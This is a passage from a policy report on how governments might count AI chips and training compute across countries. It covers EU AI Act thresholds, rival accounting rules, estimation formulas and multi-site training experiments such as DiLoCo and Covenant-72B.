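It is safer for every entry to name the host's, owner's and user's countries, and for the total to count only one country's entry. By convention, that can be the host country's entry if it keeps a ledger, the owner's if the host doesn't, and the user's if neither does. Each government can apply this rule to its own list and publish a subtotal that is ready to add to the others. Here X would count the chips, because Y has no ledger, and Z would leave them out. The ledgers would deliberately record some chips more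 than once, because someone can remove duplicates later, whereas chips that no government recorded would be missing from the total.

The convention fails if Y keeps a ledger but has overlooked the chips, because X would leave them to Y and nobody would count them. The governments have to compare their lists chip by chip to find such cases.

Comparing totals won't do, even for simple duplicates. Suppose each ledger lists the 100,000 chips and the governments compare figures in pairs. X and Y find 100,000 chips in common, and so do Y and Z, and X and Z. Subtracting these three overlaps from the sum of 300,000 leaves nothing. The correct calculation adds back the chips that all three list:

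300,000 − (3 × 100,000) + 100,000 = 100,000.

The number of these corrections grows with the number of countries, and pairs of governments can't work them out from their own counts. If every chip has a unique identifier, anyone with all the lists can merge them and delete the repeats. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes keeping the identifiers in one central database, together with each chip's owners, transfers and place of use. Removing duplicates requires only a common numbering system and either countries willing to show one another their lists or a third party they trust to merge them.

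A ledger can rely on a chip's identifier only if the identifier is securely tied to the chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme that used replica servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. A national ledger would then count chips that had left the country as still there. The paper suggests using serial numbers as a first screen and then having a powered-on chip prove its identity with a secret key built into it. It also notes that American export records show cumulative shipments rather than current stocks, so a government can't simply copy those records into a ledger.

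Runs and developers need identifiers too, but these are easier to abuse. Chips are numbered at the factory, but developers choose the numbers for their own runs, and a dishonest developer can give the two halves of a run different numbers. A company number, like those already used in finance, is more helpful. If the entries in A and B carry the same company number, anyone who sees both can add 7 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. Shell companies remain a problem, so *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests extending identity checks on the few very large customers to their ultimate owners.

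Inherited compute can be handled by listing executed and inherited operations in separate columns. The regulator compares their sum with the threshold, and the world total uses only the executed column. Separate columns also work for a run split between countries. Country A's entry would give 7 × 10^25 operations executed in A and 5 × 10^25 elsewhere, and country B's would give 5 × 10^25 executed in B and 7 × 10^25 elsewhere. Both regulators would see a run of 1.2 × 10^26, and the two local figures would add up to the same total. Here too, a shared format is enough, provided the developer truthfully reports the operations executed abroad. The executed column would have to include work that a threshold rule exempts, such as the training that Casper and colleagues would exclude because its only purpose is to reduce risks to society.

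The format has to define its columns carefully. *SLDBench v2* draws on a catalogue in which a column labelled as FLOP contains the number of parameters.

Hardware might eventually fill in these columns. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor beside each AI chip that would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, stating how much computation went into it. An auditor could trace the receipts back to the random numbers from which training began and count each contribution once. This would deal with both splitting and inheritance without relying on the developer's description of either. Ansari classifies on-chip metering as needing research and development, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to build and another four years to spread widely enough.

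Until then, the best check on a developer's declaration is a second report from the company that supplied the chips. Suppose a provider in Y reports supplying 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to a customer in Z, and the customer declares one training run of 7 × 10^25. The provider's figure doesn't show what the other 5 × 10^25 was for, but it sets an upper limit on any single run on those chips. Customers can't easily falsify it, because it comes from the provider's billing records. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers calculate each customer's total, check it against the chip-hours billed, and report it twice a year. The provider's and developer's reports describe the same operations, so the format must mark them as a pair to prevent double counting.

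A pair of reports involves at most two governments, which can exchange them directly. A customer who rents in several countries is harder to track because, as Ansari points out, each provider's records cover only its own customers and aren't combined with other providers' records. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests, as a partial solution, that American providers report on customers in allied countries to the customer's own government. If every country did the same, the home regulator of the developer in the split-run example would receive both figures and could add them without any central body. The reports would have to comply with privacy law in both countries, and European courts have struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. The scheme would also fail if the home government chose not to check the reports, and a developer with something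 to hide could base itself in a country whose government wouldn't check.

Paired reports are weakest where a developer owns its chips. Google trains models in its own data centres, so the provider and the customer are the same company, and a second report would only repeat the first. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests whistleblower protection or direct inspection in such cases. Both can work within one country, but other governments would have to trust what its inspectors told them.

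## What counts as training compute and how well it can be measured

Inspectors can check a developer's training compute figure only if they know which operations it should include. Laws and industry guidance differ on this, and the differences can change a model's total by more than the usual measurement error.

### Who has to report, and where

The most detailed official text is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission will apply the EU's AI Act to models that can do a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training starts. It must also evaluate the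 model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), the rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The guidelines don't bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Other texts set different thresholds and cover different developers:

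| Text | Threshold in operations | Who it covers | Link to the territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 (10^23 as a guide for lighter duties) | Providers of general-purpose models | Model placed on the EU market, wherever the provider is |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers that have trained or begun training such a model, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | None in the definition of a developer |
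| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Large developers, with revenue above $500 million | Model developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Former US federal rules | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Companies training such models or planning to | Companies under American law, including foreign branches |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | None | Providers of generative AI services | Services offered to the public in mainland China |
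| Frontier Model Forum's brief | None | Developers, as voluntary guidance | None |

California's law counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change. It doesn't mention distillation or data written by other models. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

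China publishes figures for its national computing capacity. A 2023 government plan aimed for more than 300 × 10^18 FLOP/s by 2025. The target is a speed and includes ordinary servers and supercomputers, so it can't be added to a list of training runs or compared directly with a count of AI chips.

California uses compute to decide which developers the law covers, but it doesn't require them to report the number of operations. The EU asks for the number, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it. Its guidelines do not list the location of the chips among the details a notification should cover, so a European list of notified models could show how much compute went into each one, but not how much of that compute was used in Europe.

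The EU also covers a model based on whether the provider offers it to Europeans, which differs from the location, ownership and use bases described earlier. A model that an American company trains in Texas belongs on the EU's list if the company sells access to it in France, but one that a French company trains in Lyon and sells only in Brazil does not. This basis suits a product safety law, but if ten jurisdictions copied it, a model on sale in all of them would appear on ten lists.

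### When a modified model becomes a new entry

Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the earlier example, three other firms each use 10^25 FLOP to adapt a base model trained with 10^26. A third of the original is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so none of the three would normally have to notify the Commission. Their combined 3 × 10^25 FLOP would not appear on the European list, although a new model trained with that much compute would be at three times the threshold.

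The three firms would each count as a provider if they could not find out or estimate how much compute went into the base model. In that case, the guidelines replace the one-third test with a fixed limit, which for modifying a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Each firm used 10^25 FLOP, which is above that limit. Whether a modification makes a firm a provider can therefore depend on what the firm knows about the base model.

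The European Commission chose a relative test because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. It expects few modifications to reach the limit at present. The test is a reasonable way to spare small firms, but it leaves gaps in a record of training compute, and the gaps are largest for modifications of the largest models.

### Which operations belong in the total

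The industry's own guidance is the *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), is a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Casper and colleagues, whose rules for teacher models and open models came up earlier, offer a third approach. The former American order gave no detailed accounting rules, but an article by Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter describes the order's method as adding pre-training and post-training compute. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text, and post-training is the later work to improve or adjust it.

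| Activity | European Commission | Former US method | Frontier Model Forum | JRC study | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Counted | Counted | Only the best variant reported in a set period | Counted | Counted, unless only to reduce risks to society |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted | Not counted | Not stated | Not counted if other models could use it | Counted |
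| Training a teacher for distillation | Not counted | Not counted | Not stated | Not counted if the teacher is fixed | Counted, unless free and open |
| Merged weights | Counted | Not stated | Counted if trained further together | Separate parts added, shared base counted once | Counted, unless free and open |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not stated | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
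| Number precision | All operations equal | Integer and floating-point both count | All operations equal | All operations equal | Not stated |

"Synthetic data" is training material that a model produced. "Merged weights" are parameters a developer makes by combining those of two or more models, for instance by averaging them.

Erben and colleagues count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters. In doubtful cases, they count a computation if it updates those parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

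The answer to the second question can change the total a great deal. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. By the study's figures, searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on the result took only about 10^11. The search didn't update any parameters, so a count based on the first question alone would leave out more than 99% of the compute. But the positions searched came from the system's own current play and would have been much less useful for training another model, so the search counts under the second question.

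General-purpose synthetic text fails both tests, because a developer can store it and use it to train any number of models. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to produce it, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's introductory notes list synthetic data generation among the activities to include. The Commission followed the Act in its guidelines. If a developer generates 100 private samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines exempt synthetic data that anyone can download, because a developer may not be able to tell it apart from other public text.

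The final guidelines also differ from their draft on distillation. The draft included teacher models, which Casper and colleagues welcomed when comparing it with their own principles. The final version says providers need not count the training of a teacher, which is a large exemption. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the training of R1, another model from which it had partly learned.

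Merged weights can produce an even larger disagreement. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one model that routes each piece of text to the parts best suited to it. Erben and colleagues would by default record only the compute of the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because combining existing models does not usually add new abilities in proportion to their total compute. The Commission would count the training compute of all ten, 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues concede that their default could hide compute, and say that regulators might have to revise it if developers exploited it.

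Researchers also disagree about whether to count safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities meant only to reduce risks to society, so that developers have no reason to skimp on them. Erben and colleagues warn against such exemptions, because training that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too, and regulators would struggle to separate the two. The Commission took a middle course, excluding tests that only diagnose problems, such as attempts to provoke bad behaviour, but counting all computation that updates the parameters, whatever its purpose. This rule is easier to apply, and a register that followed it would probably lose little accuracy.

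### One model, three totals

The effect of these choices is easiest to see with an invented model. A developer first trains a large teacher, which it never releases. The teacher writes training text for a smaller model, and the developer keeps the text private. The developer then pre-trains the smaller model on it, improves the model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and abandons several trial versions along the way. It also saves memory by having the chips repeat some calculations instead of storing the results, a technique known as recomputation. In units of 10^24 FLOP, the totals are:

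| Activity | Compute used | European Commission | Former US method | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Generating the training text | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Training the teacher | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Abandoned versions | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Recomputation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 37 | 11 | 8 | 37 |

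(The American order did not mention recomputation or abandoned versions, so the table leaves them out of its total.)

The developer would report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to the Commission, which is above the European threshold. The American method and the JRC study's tests both give 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the same model, which is below it. Casper and colleagues would count 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the American total.

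Leaving the teacher's compute out of the smaller model's entry avoids double counting and need not distort a world count, provided the teacher has its own entry. But a teacher used only inside the company may not have one. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes essential to a product, and it is unclear whether writing training text for another model qualifies. If it doesn't, the European list would include only 11 of the 37 units.

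Of the seven principles Casper and colleagues set out, the most useful for international comparison is the requirement for an itemised report. The developer would list each activity separately, with its purpose, the calculation behind the figure and the reasons for any exemption. They propose this to make the accounts easier to audit, but it would also let governments keep their own definitions. The Commission could add up the first three rows of the table, and a body calculating a world total could add up all six after checking that nobody else had already counted the teacher model's compute. Itemised reports would require developers to reveal more about their methods, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge the security risk of sending such details to regulators.

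Their other principles include allowing reasonable estimates, updating the rules regularly and setting separate thresholds for cost and compute. The separate thresholds guard against developers who arrange their work to look small on one measure. For example, a developer could reduce its compute by paying people to write training material, which takes no computation but costs more than generating the material by machine, which takes a lot. A cost threshold might catch a model that a compute threshold missed, but it would not help to add up the world's compute.

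### Calculating from the model's design

The definitions decide what to count, but the developer still needs a number for each item. One method is the multiplication of chips, time, peak speed and utilisation introduced at the beginning. The other starts from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter, giving the six in the formula.

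Under the formula, a small model can take more compute to train than a larger one if it trains on enough tokens. One language model in the Commission's guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The approximation is good for ordinary language models. Erben and colleagues apply it to Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters and get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra work of relating distant parts of a long text to one another, gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more.

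Some training runs need a different calculation. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so P should include only those. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time, using the full trillion would make the result 20 times too large. Parameters that the developer keeps fixed during fine-tuning take about four operations per token instead of six. If the chips recompute the whole prediction step, they perform about eight operations per parameter and token, a third more than the formula gives.

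Training usually represents numbers with 16 bits, but some experimental models use a single bit for each parameter. Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the formula might fall to 0.16 for these models, based on the energy that the simpler arithmetic saves. This conflicts with their own rule that every operation counts equally, because an operation that uses less energy is still one operation. With their adjustment, a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula would enter the register as 1.6 × 10^24. The equal-counting rule is safer until there is a better reason to abandon it.

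If 8-bit and 16-bit operations count equally, a chip's speed in FLOP per second depends on the number format, because a chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. It takes 29,000 H100s about 100 days to perform 10^26 FLOP at the 16-bit speed used earlier, but only about 50 days in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation. A chip register therefore has to include the format for each speed it lists, and anyone reconciling it with a list of runs has to know which format the developers used.

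### How closely the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods using 23 models for which Epoch AI had enough information to calculate both. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Earlier work they cite, which relied on guesses for some inputs, found that the methods usually agreed and differed by no more than a factor of two.

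These results are encouraging for a measure that ranges over many powers of ten. But the 23 models came from developers who had disclosed the necessary details, and those developers may keep better records than others, or their models may be more ordinary. The comparison also shows only how closely the estimates agree, and they could agree perfectly but both be wrong if they relied on the same incorrect description of the training run.

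The study recommends that developers report both estimates and that regulators use an average. Its main text proposes the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together, while its annex proposes the harmonic mean. For estimates of 1 and 1.4, these give 1.18 and 1.17, so the choice makes little difference when the estimates differ by the usual amount, though a legal rule would have to specify one. Averaging gives regulators a single number to compare with a threshold, but it does not reduce errors in the underlying records.

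The Commission lets providers use either method if, in their own best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider that reports just under 10^25 FLOP could therefore have used almost 1.3 × 10^25. The invented model above used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by the European definition, but an honest estimate could be 8.5 × 10^24, and its developer might then not notify the Commission.

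An error of this size does little harm to a threshold meant to pick out models for closer attention, because a regulator worried about models just below the threshold can lower it slightly. For a world total, it matters whether the errors are independent. If the estimates for 25 models of equal size each had an independent error of about 30%, the error in their sum would be only about 6%, because overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel. If all 25 developers assumed 40% utilisation when the true figure was 35%, every estimate would be about 14% too high, and so would the sum.

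Exemptions for small items cause more predictable errors because they all lower the total. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the result by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would excuse developers from tracking minor operations in detail if these make up less than 20% of the total. They reason that regulators think in powers of ten and shouldn't spend effort on items smaller than the measurement error. That is sensible for a threshold, but if every developer left out 20%, the world total would be 20% too low, and covering more models wouldn't reduce the error.

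The design-based formula is easier to fit to a legal definition than the chip-based count. It gives a separate figure for each stage, so an accountant can leave out whatever the rules exempt. The chip-based count covers everything the machines did, and techniques that share hardware are hard to separate. An inspector checking a European figure against chip-hours would first have to remove the recomputation and abandoned versions, and would need the developer's help to do so. Erben and colleagues still prefer the chip-based method for regulation because it is simpler and reveals less about a model's design. They advise against definitions that exempt particular techniques, for the same practical reason.

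According to the study, hardware fails about every 30 minutes at a site with 100,000 chips, so individual chip logs would be a burden to submit and read. The study suggests that regulators instead accept averages for the number of working chips, their utilisation and the running time.

An outsider would still rely on the developer for most of these figures. Cloud companies can supply an independent record, but Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. However well its rule is drafted, the Commission would need either to enforce it abroad or to get help from other governments, chiefly the American one. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for supporting data. A developer with an accurate report might well agree to this, but a dishonest one could decline.

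### Measuring from outside the software

Inspectors might avoid some of this dependence by measuring the machines themselves. In a small experiment in 2026, a researcher trained language models on two linked Nvidia V100 chips and estimated the number of operations without looking at the training software. The estimate used the chips' power use, their memory activity and the traffic between them. A separate program counted the actual operations for comparison.

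The test covered 88 training workloads that varied in model size, model shape and other settings, with ten trials of each. The researcher calibrated the estimator on two-thirds of the workloads, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this with 200 random divisions. A simple formula using all three signals had a median error of 15.1%. Power use alone did better, at 12.9%, and a small neural network using all three signals reduced the error to 10.4%.

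The result for power use is especially promising because an inspector could install electricity meters more easily than equipment to read the traffic between chips. The median error of about 10% is well within the Commission's 30% margin and smaller than the average gap between the two standard methods. Deliberately distorting the workloads raised the median error to about 25%.

The experiment used two old chips in one workstation, whereas a large cluster can have tens of thousands. The models were small and trained on random tokens, and the researcher could calibrate the estimator on known workloads running on the same hardware. An inspector at a commercial data centre would need the developer's cooperation to do this. Large clusters also have failures, cooling loads and several jobs running at once, any of which could affect the readings. The experiment shows that the physical signals contain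 enough information for a useful estimate under favourable conditions, but it is not yet known whether they do at full scale with an uncooperative developer.

Half of the workloads also had errors larger than the median, which does not show how large the worst errors were. This uncertainty may be acceptable for checking whether a declared figure is plausible, but not for enforcing a national quota.

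### When a training run has no clear end

All these methods assume that a training run has a beginning and an end. Erben and colleagues warn that this is becoming less true. Developers update models frequently, use one model to produce data for another and build new models from parts of old ones. They may also continue training after release, so it is hard to say when one model ends and the next begins.

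The Commission deals with this by defining a model broadly. A model's life starts with the large pre-training run, and any later development by the same provider counts as part of the same model, so its compute keeps accumulating. Suppose a provider releases a model after 5 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds 10^24 every month. The model will pass the European threshold in the sixth month, although no single stage used more than half that much compute.

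A cumulative figure closes an obvious gap in a threshold, but a register that lists the model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't show how much of that compute was used this year. Annual totals would require the provider to report the amount added in each period as well as the running total. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal to report only the best variant of each base model every six months would be less suitable, because it would leave out the compute used for the other variants.

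Compute has also become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and more time to work on each question. Scores on a set of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77%, and on a set of hard mathematics problems from 50% to 95%. The article estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, though OpenAI hasn't published the figures and the link between the two models is also a guess. According to the article, spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

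Distillation further weakens the connection between training compute and ability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Tools such as web search and programming software can also improve a finished model without more training. The same number of operations can therefore produce very different abilities, depending on how the developer uses them and which tools the model has afterwards.

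Counting more activities only partly answers this objection. The total would then include compute for the teacher model and the synthetic data, but an operation used for reasoning training would still count the same as one used for pre-training. Regulators could give some operations more weight than others, but researchers don't yet know what the weights should be, and a weighted total could no longer be compared with chip capacity.

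Heim and Koessler have the better reply, that a threshold is only a first filter. Epoch AI accepts that the most capable models will probably keep coming from the developers that use the most compute. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its abilities or impact. Erben and colleagues answer Sara Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds by arguing that, with this power, regulators need not keep lowering the threshold to catch small but capable models.

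That answer depends on somebody noticing the small model. It also weakens one of the study's proposed checks, which is to estimate training compute from test scores and investigate models that score unusually well for their declared compute. If better training methods can produce the same high scores, the check will flag many honest developers. It might still be useful as a reason to ask questions, but a high score would be poor evidence of a false report.

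Thresholds may also need to change. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that the Commission can concentrate on the most advanced models. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so the workload is hard to plan for. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, but two months later Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had not committed to a change.

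Raising the threshold would make sense for a regulator with limited staff, but it would interrupt the record. If the EU raised it from 10^25 to 10^26, new models between the two figures would no longer be listed on the basis of compute, and the list could shrink while the amount of training grew. A statistical register should therefore have its own, lower reporting limit that stays the same when the safety threshold changes.

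Compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability, but this matters less for a register meant to measure shares of the world's computing work. A government can count the operations each country's developers carry out without assuming that every operation is equally useful. Epoch AI also suggests regulating whole companies instead of individual models. In a register, a yearly total for each company would avoid most arguments about where one model ends and another begins.

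Training can be hard to distinguish from other uses of AI chips. In reinforcement learning, as in AlphaGo Zero's games, chips may spend most of their time running the model to produce attempts and relatively little updating its parameters. An hour later, the same chips could be doing much the same calculations to answer customers' questions. A yearly total of all AI computing would remove the need to separate the two uses, but it would not show how much of the work went into making new models.

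## Experiments in training one model at several sites

The examples so far depend on a developer being able to train one model in two or three countries. Moving a run between countries is easy, because the developer only has to save the model, copy it and resume training at the new site. A model with 100 billion parameters, plus the working records that training keeps for each parameter, takes up about 1.6 terabytes. A link of 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) can carry that in a little over 20 minutes. Using chips in several countries at the same time is much harder, because they have to keep exchanging results while they work.

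### Why training needs fast links

Most large training runs use data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a copy of the whole model and processes different text. At every step, each group computes an adjustment to the parameters. The groups then average their adjustments and apply the result, so they all begin the next step with identical copies. One slow or broken group holds up all the others.

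If the model has 100 billion parameters and each adjustment takes two bytes, every exchange is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, and takes 160 seconds on a 10 Gbit/s link. If the calculations for one step take ten seconds, the chips wait for 160 of every 170 seconds, or 94% of the time. Home internet connections are far slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way, with uploads at 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s), would take 5,000 years.

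DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, avoids most of this traffic. Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and only then compares notes with the others. If θ is the shared model at the start of a round, θ_m is site m's copy at the end and M is the number of sites, the average change is

d = [(θ_1 − θ) + (θ_2 − θ) + … + (θ_M − θ)] ÷ M.

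The sites move the shared model in the direction d, adding some momentum from earlier rounds, and all resume training from the result. In the example, sites that exchange every 500 steps work for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 160, so the chips are idle about 3% of the time.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, however, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that the savings come with a worse combined model. The original experiments found only a small loss of quality when the copies exchanged updates every 500 steps. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found a larger loss with eight machines on slow links. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 100 raised the share of time spent computing from 36% to 85%, but perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 18.7 at 100 steps to 22.7 at 500 and 28.2 at 1,000.

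Adding sites also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI infers from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much compute as training at one site to get the same result.

Later versions of the method exchange one piece of the model at a time, in the background. If the developer in the example cuts the model into 24 pieces and sends one at each step, each piece is about 8.3 gigabytes and takes 6.7 seconds to send. That fits inside a ten-second step, so the chips don't have to wait, and every parameter still gets an update every 24 steps. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, uses this schedule and also lets training continue when a site is slow or broken. A central program merges whatever updates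 have arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text.

Google's researchers trained models of up to nine billion parameters on eight separate groups of chips, and the models did about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained ones. That is better than the 1.5-fold penalty would suggest, perhaps because the groups exchanged updates often. Leading models are far larger, so neither result shows how much a very large run would lose.

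### Runs over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that link their own data centres and communities that pool machines over the internet with no central point of control. The internet runs are better documented, and much smaller. The main ones, in order of compute, are:

| Run | Organiser | Machines | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Time spent computing |
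|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B (2026) | Macrocosmos | 48 single chips | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 82% |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | Up to 14 machines of 8 chips | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 82% |
| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | No figure | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | No figure |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | Up to 20 participants with 8 or more chips each | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 94.5% |

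The FLOP figures come from the formula 6 × P × D. The last column is the share of time the chips were working instead of waiting for an exchange, not their utilisation.

Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls that run the largest of its kind. It has the most parameters of any run in the table but used the least compute, about 700 times less than Covenant-72B, because Macrocosmos stopped it after two days to save money. The run tested a different technique, in which each chip holds a slice of the model and passes its results to the next chip, so a participant needs only one ordinary data-centre chip. The 48 chips were in five US data centres, with typical link speeds of about 0.9 Gbit/s for uploads and 1.3 Gbit/s for downloads. They trained at roughly 65% of the speed of chips in one place.

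0G, a blockchain company, promotes a training method demonstrated on a model with 107 billion parameters, and Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* that four machines were used to demonstrate one with 176 billion. Such demonstrations are evidence that the software can handle a large model, but a training-run register would need to record how many operations each run actually used.

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of the internet runs. Participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). They compressed the updates by a factor of more than 146, so download links of 500 Mbit/s and upload links of 110 Mbit/s were enough. INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, had needed more than eight minutes for each exchange. According to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, the Covenant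 run began on 12 September 2025, and the organisers announced the finished model the following March.

The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, points out that Llama 2 dates from 2023. Still, the model did much better than earlier models trained over the internet. In the same comparison, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and Consilience scored 24.2%, the latter about what guessing would score with four possible answers.

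An outsider can easily calculate the total compute used to train Covenant-72B, because the organisers have published the model's size and the amount of data, but the public record doesn't contain the information needed to divide that total among countries for a national ledger. At least 70 participants joined at some point, with about 17 contributing to an average round, and anyone with the hardware could join without the organisers' approval. Lidin and colleagues call the run globally distributed but don't name the countries. They counted participants from a public blockchain, which records an identifier for each one, and the identifiers can change hands.

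CNCF's *Breaking the single datacenter assumption* (2026) describes a far smaller set-up, with Nvidia chips in Quebec, AMD chips in Atlanta and the controlling servers in Frankfurt. If AI chips were counted by location, Canada and the United States would each record some of them, but Germany would record none, although the work was directed from there.

Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread across sites than pre-training, because the machines that generate attempts at a problem can use a copy of the model that is a few steps old. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Generating the attempts used about four times as much compute as the training itself. But the company trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, at one site.

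### Companies that link their own data centres

Large companies have thousands of similar chips at each site and can pay for good connections between sites. Nvidia trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on 3,072 chips in one data centre and then on about as many split between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Training across the two sites ran at more than 96% of the single-site speed. Paris and Berlin are closer than that, so distance alone wouldn't stop a company from training across a European border.

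Google has shown that the links between sites need not be especially fast. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a model of 12 billion parameters in four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional methods. In simulations with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 Gbit/s, against 198 Gbit/s for conventional training. In real experiments, models trained with the new method had an average accuracy of 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training.

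These speeds matter for legal definitions. Ansari notes that the former American reporting rule for clusters applied to machines with networking above 100 Gbit/s. That was a sensible way to recognise a single training system in 2023, but a definition based on fast links now misses some groups of machines that can train one model.

The largest known multi-site run is probably much bigger than any of these tests. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres, but Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that it isn't clear how many there were or how far apart. Epoch AI puts the largest of these models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 40 times the compute used for Covenant-72B, and above the European threshold.

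When outsiders know where linked sites are, the sites tend to be in one country. SemiAnalysis describes three Google sites about 15 miles apart around Omaha and Council Bluffs, and another about 50 miles away in Lincoln. A run that used all four would cross the border between Iowa and Nebraska, but a national ledger would still count all of its compute in the United States.

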